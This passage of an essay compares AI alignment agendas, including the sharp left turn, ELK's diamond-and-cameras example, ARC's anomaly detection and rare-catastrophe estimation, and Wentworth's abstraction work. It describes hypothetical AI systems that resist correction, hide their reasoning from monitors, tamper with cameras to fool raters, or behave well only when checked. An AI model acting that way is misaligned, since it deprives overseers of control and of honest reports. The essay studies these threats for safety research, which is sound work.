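One reader of the post replied that the tasks may not be related in this way, because the solution to the sharp left turn might depend on how developers load values into the system. Suppose they found a way for an AI to learn human values from people, and something about that process kept the values stable as the AI got smarter. This would be progress on the hard problem, but it might not give them a simple way to make an AI that wants diamonds. They might have to run the whole value-learning process again with diamonds as its target.

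The reply shows that "easier" can mean two things. The diamond task is easier in the sense that it has fewer requirements, but Soares's conclusion follows only if any solution to the harder task can be turned into a solution to the easier one. Having fewer requirements doesn't guarantee that. For example, a parent may know how to raise a kind child without knowing how to raise one who cares only about diamonds, although diamonds are much simpler to define than kindness.

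Turner raised the related objection that the diamond task may be harder than aligning an AI with several values. He thinks an AI that would still want to maximize a single quantity after reflecting on its goals is unnatural and probably extremely hard to build. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he works through his plan to instil a value for diamonds early in training. The remaining uncertainties, such as whether the AI learns the right concept early enough, seem to him like normal research problems.

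Soares doubted that this would work, for much the same reason as Shah, and added that even partial success wouldn't teach researchers how to aim an idealized mind in theory. This suggests that Soares wants a general understanding of how to point a mind at any chosen concept, whereas Turner needs only one training process that produces one acceptable set of values. Still, anyone with a plan for the harder task ought to be able to explain why their method wouldn't also work for diamonds, though they don't need to design a diamond maximizer to do so.

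### Learning to care before learning to resist

In *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* (May 2026), Wyeth argues that all approaches to alignment share one obstacle, the "hard core", which is making reinforcement learning (RL) robust. Wyeth agrees that the sharp left turn is a danger but treats it as separate from this obstacle, which does not depend on capabilities jumping at a particular moment.

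Wyeth admits that it would be surprising if very different approaches all met the same obstacle, but thinks the large number of failed proposals points to a common cause. How strongly the failures support this depends on how often such proposals would fail anyway. Suppose ten approaches have all failed, and a common obstacle would guarantee this. If each approach instead had separate difficulties and a 50% chance of failing, all ten would fail only about one time in a thousand, so the failures would be very strong evidence of a common obstacle. If each had a 95% chance of failing, all ten would fail about 60% of the time, and the evidence would be weak. Most attempts at hard research problems fail, so the second case seems closer to the truth, and the argument has to rest mainly on the mechanism Wyeth describes.

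The mechanism begins with the relation between a machine and the person it should serve, which Wyeth argues nobody can write down exactly. Nobody has a formula for a particular human being. A shortcut such as "whoever has access to this terminal" fails if the machine seizes the terminal, since the machine would then serve itself. Researchers have tried to formalize the relation in *assistance games*, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning what they are. But these games assume that the person is perfectly rational, or that somebody can specify exactly how the person departs from rationality.

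Machines learn to recognize cats even though nobody can write a formula for a cat either. Wyeth accepts this but points out that such learning is often as fragile as the cow detector's was. Human preferences are also much harder to learn than the appearance of a cat. People want different things in different circumstances, and no single observation reveals everything they want. The machine also has to learn how to act, in far more situations than anyone could show it. Wyeth therefore thinks it has to learn interactively, by trying actions and seeing what happens, which already takes a lot of competence.

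Fragile learning isn't usually a disaster, because developers can release a system, see what goes wrong and repair it. This works as long as people are more capable than the system. A system competent enough to learn what a person wants may also be competent enough to interfere with the repairs, and it may have reason to interfere if it hasn't yet learned to care about that person. So the learning has to be robust before developers have had the chance to make it robust through trial and correction.

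Wyeth is more pessimistic because of reinforcement learning theory. In some environments, an agent that explores enough to guarantee it will eventually act optimally must also make catastrophic mistakes. Suppose one of two doors permanently traps anyone who goes through it, and the doors look identical from outside. An agent can't find out which door it is by experiment without risking being trapped. Humans mostly survive in such a world because they are born with pain and disgust, which keep them away from many dangers. Training may give an AI similar instincts for its own survival, but the AI has no obvious reason to treat damage to people's ability to correct it as a trap.

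The argument depends on the order in which two abilities appear. If a system can interfere with its training before it can learn to care about a person, its developers will for a time have to correct a system that can resist and doesn't yet care. If it can learn to care first, they have a period in which it can acquire the right values and can't yet stop them from fixing mistakes. Turner's plan depends on the second order, since he wants to instil values early, while people can still supervise training. Wyeth gives reasons to expect the first order but hasn't measured the level of competence at which either ability appears, and says only that competence "may" be needed before a system can learn to care at all.

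Language models are the most obvious challenge to the claim that a system must be a competent agent before it can learn much about people. One reader pointed out that they already use human language, in which a few words can pick out a person or a set of preferences far more compactly than a formula could. Developers can therefore write down principles and train a model to follow them, as in constitutional AI. A model also learns these words mostly from existing text, before much training as an agent. Another participant replied that later reinforcement learning may shift what the words mean to the model, towards whatever earns more reward. And a model that understands what someone wants doesn't necessarily care about it. Still, the objection weakens the claim about learning. It does less to weaken the claim about caring, but Wyeth makes that claim more tentatively.

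Wyeth considers whether developers could avoid the difficulty by monitoring the system's reasoning and intervening when they see a bad plan. A competent, misaligned system would have an incentive to make its reasoning hard to read. If the developers catch it doing so, they can return to an earlier stage of training and try again. But if they repeat this until they see nothing wrong, they may end up with a system whose bad plans they can't detect.

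### Which plans "every" covers

Wyeth accepts that proving the claim would require showing that the difficulty affects all known paths to a solution, but the same post describes a path that avoids it. Developers could scan a person's brain and run a detailed simulation of it, known as an *upload*. The scanner wouldn't need to be intelligent, because somebody would point it at the right person. The copy would have that person's preferences from the start, except those that depend on which of the two it is. To make it smarter than the original, the developers could let it pause the world around it whenever it wanted time to think. This path would never put a half-aligned learner in a position to resist correction.

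Wyeth first defines alignment as building a person's preferences into a smarter machine, and concedes that uploading would achieve this. But brain scanning is apparently decades behind AI, so Wyeth adopts a second definition, building an intelligent machine that quickly *learns* to share a person's preferences without damaging them. The difficulty about the order of learning applies to every plan under the second definition, because that definition already includes learning. Under the first, it applies to most plans but not to uploading.

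Uploading also bears on Soares's comparison. People who made a good upload would have a capable machine with human values, but they might still not know how to build a diamond maximizer. They would have copied a mind that already had suitable values, so they would never have needed the general ability to point a mind at a chosen concept.

The other exception is nearer to existing technology. Wyeth suspects that systems trained mainly to predict, such as the Scientist AI that Yoshua Bengio has proposed, are less likely to interfere seriously with their training. The objection to such systems is that they are much less useful than agents. How much that matters depends on what a plan needs them to do. A predictive system might be much worse than an agent at running a company but still good enough to advance a particular science.

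Wyeth had also proposed a different kind of plan. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes a system that learns to imitate a person. Wyeth considers the biggest obstacle to be making sure that the system never has to predict the world beyond that person. Developers would need a very carefully constructed learning environment, and Wyeth wasn't sure how difficult this would be. This obstacle is different from the hard core, though a system may not be able to imitate someone well enough without running into the hard core too.

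Soares also leaves room for plans that avoid the difficulty. He describes the sharp left turn as something "every viable alignment plan will probably need to grapple with", and the word "viable" excludes many plans. He says that sufficiently good global coordination would be enough to win, but thinks the world is nowhere near achieving it. He rejects a later version of Drexler's idea because he expects more general systems to end the world before people using narrow ones could save it. In both cases, he objects that the alternative will come too late or lose to a more powerful competitor.

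So the difficulty is common to plans that people could complete in time and that would produce systems useful enough to compete. This is a weaker claim than that the difficulty belongs to the alignment problem itself, although it may matter most to someone choosing what to work on now. It is also easier to overturn, because a long pause in AI development or much faster progress in brain scanning would bring uploading back into consideration, even without any discovery about how machines learn values. Predictive systems, the other exception, could also help if they turned out to be useful enough to speed up the neuroscience that uploading requires.

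## The view that hard parts are found by comparing plans

Soares and Wyeth each argued that nearly every plan faces the same difficulty, though each had to exclude some plans to make that claim. John Wentworth and Paul Christiano study how particular plans fail and generalize from the failures, without assuming that their conclusions hold for every plan. They differ on how early to generalize and on whether a researcher needs a concrete example of a difficulty before organizing work around it.

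### Plans as predictions

In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), Wentworth compares a high-school student who wants to be a doctor with an inventor in 1940 who wants to build an electronic amplifier from solid materials. The steps to becoming a doctor are well known, so the student can just try to complete each one. The inventor has no known steps to follow. The theories of the time didn't work, the first devices failed, and nobody could easily tell which assumption was wrong.

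Wentworth advises the inventor to sketch several plans, treat each as a prediction of how the work might go, and look for robust bottlenecks, which are subproblems that hold up many of the plans. The inventor would build prototypes quickly, even from odd materials, and find ways to see the fields and charges inside them. When a prototype did something strange, the inventor would work out which variables to control to reproduce it. Wentworth thinks this would have helped on almost any route to an amplifier. On the route people actually took, it might have drawn attention to very pure silicon and to the surfaces between different materials, which both proved important. He chose the example knowing how it turned out, so it illustrates the advice more than it supports it.

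His reason for the advice is that a subproblem that blocks plans with very different assumptions will probably also block plans nobody has thought of, including the one that eventually works. This is an inference from a sample, so it depends on how representative the sample is. Suppose somebody starts with no idea what share of plans a subproblem blocks, then finds that it blocks all ten plans they examine. If the ten are a random sample, the probability that it blocks the next plan is 11/12, or about 92%. If the ten are variations on two ideas, the sample size is closer to two, which would give a probability of 75%.

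In the invented example from the first section, A is a robust bottleneck when it costs 12. Discovering plan 4 would refute a claim that every plan needs A, but not Wentworth's kind of claim, since A would still limit three of the four plans. It would only give people a good reason to work on F.

### Tracing one bottleneck through several plans

Wentworth has worked for years on the bottleneck of understanding abstraction, the subject of the work on natural abstractions that passed Soares's test. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes how this problem arises in lines of research that otherwise have little in common.

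One of the plans is Wentworth's own preferred one, which he calls retargeting the search. Researchers would learn to read an AI's internal concepts, find one that would make a good goal, and write it into the part of the system that directs its planning. Suppose they tried this with an existing technique for editing facts in a language model, which looks for simple components of the network that seem to match a concept. Wentworth expects the components to be *polysemantic*, meaning each represents several unrelated things, so the technique wouldn't work reliably. He thinks this happens because researchers guess at the unit of meaning, picking neurons or directions in the network's activity because these are easy to measure. Researchers need to find the right unit and a reliable way to express the human concept they are looking for, and both are questions about abstraction.

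The theory of *embedded agents* studies agents that are part of the world they act on. One problem in this field is to write a function that checks whether a detailed physical simulation contains something that copies itself, as a bacterium does. The copies won't match atom for atom, so the function needs a definition of what counts as a copy. Wentworth guesses that finding this definition is about 80% of the problem. Another problem concerns what people want. Someone who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a concept in that person's mind, and nobody has a general method for finding the thing in the world that it refers to.

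Wentworth finds the same bottleneck in a third approach. Some researchers think alignment depends on getting better at philosophy, because people are bad at working out what they want. Wentworth estimates that 60 to 80% of philosophy is finding precise definitions for concepts people already use.

Abstraction may look robust in these examples only because three different problems share a name: finding the right unit inside a network, defining a copy, and connecting a thought to a tree. A broad enough name will cover something on any list of subproblems. Nearly every plan also requires "understanding AI better", but a researcher would learn very little from that about what to do. Wentworth hopes for a single theorem that would show how structures inside a trained system come to match particular structures in its environment, and he expects it to help with all three lines of research. If one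 result did lead to progress on several plans, that would be good evidence that they had shared a bottleneck.

Wentworth's change of mind in 2022 was a small test of the method. His plan had been to point an AI at human values. After reading Yudkowsky and Soares, he decided that corrigibility was probably a better target, if it turned out to be coherent. This changed his priorities only slightly, and abstraction remained the bottleneck. Somebody who had organized all their research around describing human values would have had to change much more. But the old and new plans share most of their steps, since both involve finding a concept inside an AI and pointing the system at it. A harder test would use a plan that doesn't involve finding concepts inside an AI.

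### Finding the right way to divide a problem

A plan divides alignment into subproblems, but Wentworth thinks researchers aren't free to divide it however they like. Wentworth illustrates this with a conversation about an imaginary company where one team has to gather a big pile of rocks and another has to test widgets. Their manager decides that they can work separately as long as they coordinate on office space. The widget team then plans to pay someone to take away all the rocks, and to test the widgets with a machine that will shake the whole building. The manager approves both ideas because neither affects office space.

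The manager chose a division without checking whether the two jobs were separate. Wentworth thinks the problem itself determines which parts can be handled almost independently, and people have to study the problem to find them. A bad division can also make a problem look harder than it is. Someone who tries to describe a neural network as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, may need an enormous tree. They might conclude that the network is hopelessly complicated, when a decision tree is just a poor way to describe it.

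This partly answers the question of whether difficulty belongs to the problem or to the plan. Some difficulties come from dividing the problem badly, and a better division removes them. Turner makes this complaint about the division into outer and inner alignment. The difficulties that remain under a good division belong to the problem. But researchers would need to recognize a good division before solving the problem, and Wentworth doesn't offer a general test for one.

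Wentworth does have examples from other fields. An engineer who wants to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio might make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal one, but this isn't enough. If the internal signal is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the device leaks its square, the correlation is zero, but a listener can still tell whether the signal was 0. The right requirement is zero *mutual information*, a quantity from information theory that is zero only when the leak reveals nothing about the signal. An eavesdropper can't get around that requirement by being cleverer. Wentworth wants equally reliable definitions for the concepts that alignment depends on.

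The definitions don't have to be exact. If a proxy is never more than ε away from what people really want, the option that scores highest on the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best option, because the proxy can overrate the winner by ε and underrate the best option by ε. The danger, as with Turner's graders, is a proxy that is very wrong in a few situations. So Wentworth's standard for understanding a concept is an approximation that holds everywhere, even if it is a little rough.

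The evidence that such concepts exist comes mainly from physics. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth describes a box of gas. The molecules collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their motion grows until almost nothing about the starting state helps predict what happens later. Only a few facts stay useful, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would therefore all have to summarize the gas the same way.

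Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have built a mathematical theory of such summaries, which they call *natural latents*. Roughly, a natural latent is information that an observer could recover from many separate parts of a system and that accounts for what the parts reveal about each other. The theory helps identify which information a high-level description should contain, but it helps much less with how to represent that information or with the laws that connect the quantities. Wentworth thinks it is even less clear how a neural network comes to represent such things.

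### Which plans count

*The Plan − 2025 Update* calls abstraction the most robust bottleneck on which "(not-otherwise-doomed) plans get stuck". Wentworth also lists about half a dozen popular ideas that don't seem to require understanding abstraction, but he considers all of them doomed. Leaving out such plans can raise the estimated probability that a subproblem blocks the next plan. In the earlier calculation, that probability was 92% because the subproblem blocked all ten plans in the sample. Including six dismissed plans that avoid it would lower the probability to 61%.

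One dismissed idea is that alignment might happen by default. If AI systems naturally develop humanlike concepts, ordinary training with rewards might be enough to point them at the right ones. Wentworth gives this roughly a 10% chance. He expects the systems to develop such concepts, but thinks human raters make systematic errors and that a capable system would learn to produce whatever the raters wrongly approve of. This plan depends on abstractions being natural, but nobody needs to understand them, so it could succeed without solving Wentworth's bottleneck.

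Another plan is to release systems, find problems and fix them. Wentworth objects that people can't fix a problem they haven't noticed, and that training on human feedback rewards a system for hiding problems. He adds that if ordinary trial and error can solve a problem, developers will solve it anyway, so extra effort should go to whatever is left. This is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it defines the hard part as the part that other people won't solve by default. By that definition, abstraction could be the hard part even if trial and error solved most of alignment.

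Wentworth also dismisses the hope of handing alignment research to AI. He compares the people who would do this to a client who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. A better expert won't help much, because the client doesn't understand the request. He concludes that people mostly need to improve their own understanding of alignment. Even if he is right, this supports work on understanding in general, and he needs a further argument to show that people should understand abstraction first.

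Developers already train their models on human feedback and fix the problems they find, so the ideas Wentworth dismisses include those closest to current practice. He may be right to dismiss them all, but his claim about abstraction then depends on a separate argument against each one. A mistake in one of those arguments would weaken the claim more than another example of a plan blocked by abstraction would support it. His other evidence is that researchers with different agendas have moved towards similar problems, and its strength depends on how independent those researchers were.

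### Concepts that may not be natural

Readers of the 2025 update raised a different objection, which applies even to the plans that Wentworth accepts. The useful summary of a gas is the same for everyone because of how molecules behave, but one reader argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built. An AI with a different kind of mind might therefore have no reason to form them. The way people's values change as they reflect may also depend on human minds. Developers would then have to point the AI at something indirect, such as whatever people would want after thinking carefully. The reader doubted that an AI would learn this idea unless somebody taught it, or that researchers would know how to point the AI at it afterwards.

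If this is right, abstraction is still a bottleneck, but a complete theory of natural abstraction would leave another that might be larger. Researchers could find the AI's concepts of trees and temperature but not the ones they needed most. The objection is strongest against the version of the plan that targets human values. Corrigibility might be easier for an AI to represent, since it doesn't require a full account of what people care about, but Wentworth was unsure that it was a coherent concept.

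Another reader doubted that a mind has a single place to write a new goal, because a person's values are spread across habits, principles, memories and relationships. Editing someone's mind might get them to work on a maths problem for ten minutes, but giving them a new purpose for life would be far harder, perhaps about as hard as building a new mind with the right values. Wentworth's plan depends on advanced AI being easier to edit than this. He treats that as an open question, and thinks that understanding abstraction would greatly improve interpretability either way.

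The same reader compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy. Many separate ideas go into a strong economy, and no single one limits it. If concepts are like that, researchers could make steady progress on particular kinds of concept without ever finding the general theorem that Wentworth wants.

### Proposing a plan and trying to break it

Christiano starts by proposing one specific way to train an AI. He then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces what he calls egregious misalignment, meaning an AI that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. If he finds such a story, he revises the plan or replaces it. The story doesn't have to be likely, only consistent with what he knows about the world. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted this standard, which lets researchers reject most ideas on paper. ARC accepts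 that they may miss methods that would work because real AI systems have some helpful structure.

His own sequence of plans is an example. In the first, an AI predicts the results of its actions as video, and people rate the videos. This fails if the AI finds a way to secretly take control of the cameras and show people something pleasant. The next plan added AI assistants to point out what the raters had missed. That fails if the AI knows things the assistants can't work out, such as what code is running on a computer out of view. A third plan was to search only for models of the world that people could understand with help.

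Christiano then imagined a failure in which the AI modelled everything as atoms, and people could follow the atoms without learning anything about the events they cared about. This story was inconsistent because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer itself. But he could repair it by giving the AI a model that was merely unfamiliar to people, so he went back to revising the plan. Checking the failure stories matters as much as checking the plans, since a researcher who accepts an impossible story may discard a good plan.

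Christiano gave himself a 25 to 50% chance of finding a plan for which he couldn't tell such a story. If he failed, he hoped to combine the stories into an account of why alignment was difficult, perhaps as a simple case in which misalignment seemed unavoidable. Wentworth has a similar aim, but he looks for what many plans have in common, while Christiano designs each plan to avoid the previous plan's failure. Christiano's sample is therefore far from random, and he learns much more about one family of plans than about plans that start somewhere else.

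### The diamond and the cameras

This work led to ELK, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. When ARC published its first technical report, it described ELK as central to alignment. The standard example, which ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) repeats, is a diamond in a vault with several cameras. An AI, the *predictor*, forecasts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. It may forecast a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras.

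To forecast the pictures in both cases, the predictor probably has to represent the thief. So developers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train it on cases where people know the answer.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer. Both give the same answer whenever the person is right, and the developers chose training cases where they were confident that people were right. But the developers need the reporter for cases where the tampering is good enough to fool people, and in those cases the two answers differ.

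Developers could give the people AI assistants to help them catch more tampering. But the reporter might then learn to report what people with assistants would believe, and the failure would return with subtler tampering. A better proposal therefore has to provide some reason for training to favour the translator when both reporters fit the data. The difficulty appears at the step where developers train the reporter, and the plan will fail there even if the predictor works perfectly and people ask sensible questions.

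This problem is narrower than the one Soares criticized. A researcher who worked on ELK replied to him that ELK aimed to get reliable answers to a limited set of questions that would be enough to judge an action's consequences. The researcher said ELK was never meant to reveal everything an AI was thinking, to let people ask an AI whether it was being deceptive, or to solve the sharp left turn.

### What ARC did next

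In a 2022 post, ARC proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which means explaining why the predictor normally shows the diamond in place, then detecting cases where it shows the diamond for some other reason. People wouldn't need to interpret the predictor's internal representations, because the unusual mechanism would itself be a warning.

By November 2025 ARC was concentrating on a narrower goal. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman imagines training an AI against a *catastrophe detector*, a system that labels the AI's outputs as catastrophic or not. He sees two main obstacles. An AI smarter than the detector could fool it. And if catastrophes are very rare, developers who run the AI on random inputs may never see one, so they can't estimate how often catastrophes happen. Neyman believes that ARC's research can address both obstacles, but the post is almost entirely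 about the second.

Neyman gives a simple example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding a catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ tries. But if researchers know from the AI's structure that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples, or three million in total, and multiply the results. Real networks have far more complicated structure, and ARC expects explanations of their structure to be too long and strange for people to read, so an algorithm would have to use them.

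ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any kind of network, there is an algorithm that uses an explanation of the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as well as sampling would in the same time. If there is time for 10,000 runs of the network, for example, the algorithm's squared error should average at most one ten-thousandth of the variance of the outputs. The algorithm also has to be *mechanistic*, which ARC can't yet define exactly. Roughly, it may not assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has seen. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, a rough argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it returns 1 on all hundred inputs that somebody checks. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no further explanation gives about 0.0001, because it uses 1 for the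 hundred checked inputs and still assumes an average of 0 for the rest. This caution is useful if the network might behave well only when somebody is checking, though it seems perverse if the network behaves the same either way.

In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reported a method that beats sampling, both in theory and in experiments, on a simple kind of untrained network. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks. Trained networks are harder because the algorithm needs information about the structure that training has added. Michael Winer of ARC writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single interesting example of this. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who became sceptical of the agenda, also considers finding explanations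 a major obstacle. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argues that an algorithm with limited computing power has to decide which parts of a model are worth explaining, and that nobody knows how to make it do this well.

According to Winer, mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the work closest to the diamond problem, is now mostly "on the back burner". Nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Winer lists it as an optional part of the plan, although it would help against both deception and reward hacking if it worked.

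ARC has made progress on estimating rare events but hasn't solved the problem it began with. That progress doesn't show that estimation was the plan's bottleneck. Neyman says one advantage of the new goal was that it was more concrete than the earlier ones, and concrete problems are easier to make progress on whether or not they are the bottleneck.

### Whether a hard part has to be concrete

Wentworth raised a version of this worry in 2022, in the comments on Soares's post about plans that miss the hard bits. Christiano had written there that researchers should find and work on the hardest concrete difficulties they can understand. He thought Soares was relying on a rough intuition that had not yet been tested much against experiments or formal reasoning.

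Wentworth objected that this assumes the hard part is not finding a faithful concrete version of the problem. If it is, researchers who work only on what they can already state clearly will make slow progress, or none. He also thought researchers learn too narrow a lesson from a single failure of a single plan. In his view, similar failures soon appear in many plans, and researchers should try to describe what those failures share, even while their sense of it is vague. Until they can, they should mostly ignore plans that don't seem to address it. He thought waiting for a precise statement was like refusing to form any opinion about an updated vaccine until the final clinical trial was over.

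Christiano replied that he meant a difficulty is "concrete" if a researcher can describe cases where it makes particular plans fail, can point to where it appears when someone breaks the problem into parts, and would change their mind if it turned out not to appear there. He didn't mean that it had to be formal. ELK meets this standard because the reporter can learn to predict people's beliefs, the failure happens during training, and a method that reliably produced the translator would show that the difficulty was gone.

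Christiano did not yet think the sharp left turn met this standard. He agreed that if someone studied many plausible plans and saw them fail in similar ways, it would be reasonable to name the common difficulty. But he thought existing plans failed for more basic reasons, and he knew of none that survived those and then failed in a way that only a sharp left turn could explain. He compared the dispute to one in cryptography, where one person wants to fix a known attack that intercepts messages between two parties, and a sceptic replies that the real difficulty is that security is hard. He thought that if there is a deeper pattern, somebody should be able to show it in a particular case.

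Wentworth called this a good reply and said he basically accepted it. Another participant worried that under Wentworth's approach, a researcher could spend unlimited time trying to formalize a part of the problem that doesn't exist. Wentworth answered that the approach has two safeguards. If the difficulty isn't real, researchers probably won't notice a pattern in the first place, and if they imagine one, they are likely to discover the mistake when they try to formalize it. The second safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because formalization can also fail when the problem is real but very hard. Wentworth can therefore attribute several years without a general theory of abstraction to the problem's difficulty, while a critic can conclude that there is no single thing to find.

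Abstraction meets Christiano's standard better than the sharp left turn does, because Wentworth can point to the step in an interpretability plan where somebody has to translate between the network's concepts and a person's, and can describe what goes wrong there. Christiano counted mismatches between an AI's concepts and people's among the concrete problems for ELK.

Christiano doesn't require a failure to have happened. This matters because Soares might call the comparison unfair, since the sharp left turn concerns systems that nobody has built. The thief who fools the cameras is imaginary, and ARC also imagines AI systems whose abilities reach far beyond their training, for example by reasoning through longer chains of logic or by learning from trial and error after release. It then checks whether a proposed solution would keep working as those abilities grow. Christiano said that some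 of these cases posed real problems but that none looked fatal to his approach. He asked Soares for an example that did, or for a more precise argument that the cases nobody can describe are likely to be much worse than the ones people can describe.

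## Whether rival plans are solving the same problem

Christiano and Soares disagreed partly because they expected different kinds of AI system. Christiano concentrated on systems that acquire their abilities during training, and Soares on systems that gain many of their abilities in some other way. Other researchers want different results from AI. In either case, two people can name different hard parts of alignment and both be right, even if the choice of method doesn't affect how hard any problem is.

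### Five results a plan might aim for

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, noticed that researchers who said they wanted safe AI often had different outcomes in mind. Dai suggested asking them for their *success stories*, the scenarios in which their research helps bring about a good future. Dai described five such stories.

A *sovereign* is an AI that takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values. A *pivotal tool* performs one limited but decisive task, such as stopping anyone from building a hostile superintelligence, and then waits for instructions. A *corrigible contender* acts on its users' short-term preferences and competes for resources and influence with other AIs, some of which may be unaligned. An *interim improver* is a limited, fairly safe AI that does work such as curing diseases while world powers hold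 back more capable systems. A *research assistant* helps a leading project extend its lead or do its safety research.

Dai rated the five stories on several demands, including these three:

| Success story | Difficulty of the safety work | Reliance on human safety | Required lead over competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | Very high | Low | High |
| Pivotal tool | Medium | High | High |
| Corrigible contender | High | High | None |
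| Interim improver | Low | Medium | None |
| Research assistant | Low | Medium | Low |

"Human safety" here roughly means people's ability to handle what AI gives them. For example, an AI might give people power faster than their moral judgment could adapt, or offer them arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

Lowering one demand usually raises another. A pivotal tool is easier to make safe than a sovereign, but its owners may be tempted to misuse it every time they use it, whereas a sovereign's developers face that temptation mainly while they are building it. A corrigible contender doesn't need a lead, but Dai thinks it can't give up any capability for safety, because its competitors won't. The interim improver seems to do well on all three demands, but it is the only one of the five that assumes strong global coordination, which makes much of its difficulty political.

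These are rough judgments, and readers disputed some of them. One thought the pivotal tool relied very little on human safety, because its developers would be competent and careful. Another replied that careful developers make a human failure less likely, but the plan relies on them just as much. The first reader also gave an example command, in which the speaker asks the AI for the power to shut down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption as possible, and tells it to interpret the whole request as the speaker intended. An AI that could do this would already understand and respect much of what people want, so "medium" may be too low.

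The low ratings also cover only part of the route to a good future. Dai credited the idea of the interim improver to Shah, who had imagined people using limited AI while they worked out what they valued. If they still wanted an AI that pursued those values without supervision, they would solve that problem later. Suppose the improver takes 3 years of work and the sovereign takes 12. If people eventually want a sovereign, the improver plan takes 15 years, and its hardest part is the same as the sovereign plan's. The extra 3 years may be worthwhile, because the improver would give people more time to do the other 12 years of work. But researchers working on the two plans would name different hard parts only because those working on the improver leave out the later work on the sovereign.

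### Which result to hold fixed

Comparing plans fairly therefore requires judging them by the same result. Carlsmith starts from two goals. *Safety* means avoiding a loss of control over AI, and *Benefits* means access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do. Carlsmith calls reaching both goals "victory".

People can reach victory in three ways. They can *avoid* the alignment problem by never building superintelligent agents and instead getting the benefits from, for example, emulated human brains or many fast AI agents only somewhat better than humans. They can *handle* it by building superintelligent agents but using them only for tasks where that is safe, perhaps mathematics research, and relying on other labour for the rest. Or they can *solve* it by learning to draw out the agents' main beneficial capabilities safely.

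Carlsmith concentrates on "solving the problem", partly because developers may build superintelligent agents soon whether or not that is wise. But someone who wants to know whether difficulty depends on the method should use "victory" as the common goal when comparing plans, because it describes what people want from AI without specifying how they must get it. Using "solving the problem" as the common goal would exclude uploads by definition, as Wyeth's second definition of alignment did.

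A developer could achieve victory in Carlsmith's sense even if a rogue AI built by someone else was already loose and about to take over. The sovereign and the pivotal tool in two of Dai's stories are supposed to prevent such a takeover. A corrigible contender might not, so anyone comparing the plans has to either ignore this advantage or add the work of ending the danger to the contender's plan.

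The sovereign also needs what Carlsmith calls complete alignment, which means fully sharing the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. Carlsmith doubts that people need this to get the main benefits. The usual argument that they do assumes that nobody will be able to contain or correct a superintelligent AI, that it will pursue its long-term goals to an extreme, and that slightly wrong goals would then ruin the future. Carlsmith takes none of this for granted, and thinks that limits on an AI's options or rules such as one against lying could help.

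Someone who insists on complete alignment may want the same result as Carlsmith but believe that only complete alignment would be safe. Their apparent disagreement about the goal would then be a disagreement about how superintelligent systems will behave.

### Working on the worlds one expects

Soares had complained that most plans would not keep an AI aligned through a sharp left turn. Shah basically agreed about the plans he considered, but he thought a sharp left turn was unlikely and said he was trying to solve alignment "in the worlds I do expect". He added that his reason for ignoring the possibility was not that it would be hopeless. His own plan was to make the people and tools overseeing an AI's training as good as possible at detecting problems in its behavior and reasoning.

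Richard Ngo, whom Soares had criticized alongside Shah, thought Soares's view had perhaps a 20% chance of being right. He thought more researchers should focus on worlds where alignment is hard, but was very unsure how far beyond human level a sharp left turn would come.

Two people can agree about what each plan would achieve and still choose different ones. Suppose a plan based on oversight has a 70% chance of success without a sharp left turn and a 5% chance with one, while a more theoretical plan has a 40% chance either way. If someone thinks the turn is 20% likely, the oversight plan has a 57% chance of success and is the better choice. If they think it is 80% likely, that chance falls to 18%, and the theoretical plan is better. The two people will also disagree about which part of alignment is hard. Since they already agree about the plans, they need evidence about the turn to settle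 these disagreements.

Shah's view had changed little by December 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him. Shah, who leads work on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely and expected people to see problems coming. He accepted that good behaviour might fail to generalize when AIs first became powerful enough to take over. But he thought researchers could already use trial and error to make progress on the underlying problems, such as overseeing systems more capable than people.

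### How capable the system is

Researchers who agree about how AI will develop may still be thinking about different stages of it. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, distinguishes systems that are less capable than humans, roughly as capable, and wildly superintelligent. The stage a researcher focuses on depends partly on forecasts and partly on what the researcher fears. If roughly human-level systems can do the remaining alignment research, people may never have to align a much more capable system unaided. Researchers who fear that AIs will take control of the future may focus on superintelligent systems, while those who fear that people will miss the chance to use AI well, because it gives persuasive answers but not honest ones, will probably focus on roughly human-level systems.

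Some difficulties shrink as systems become more capable. A weak system may not understand what people want, but a superintelligent one could answer any question about human values that people managed to state precisely. It could probably also explain why it holds its beliefs and identify inputs that would make it misbehave, though people would still have to get honest answers from it. Other difficulties grow, because a weak system can't secretly gain much power but a more capable one might, and it may also reason with concepts no human can understand.

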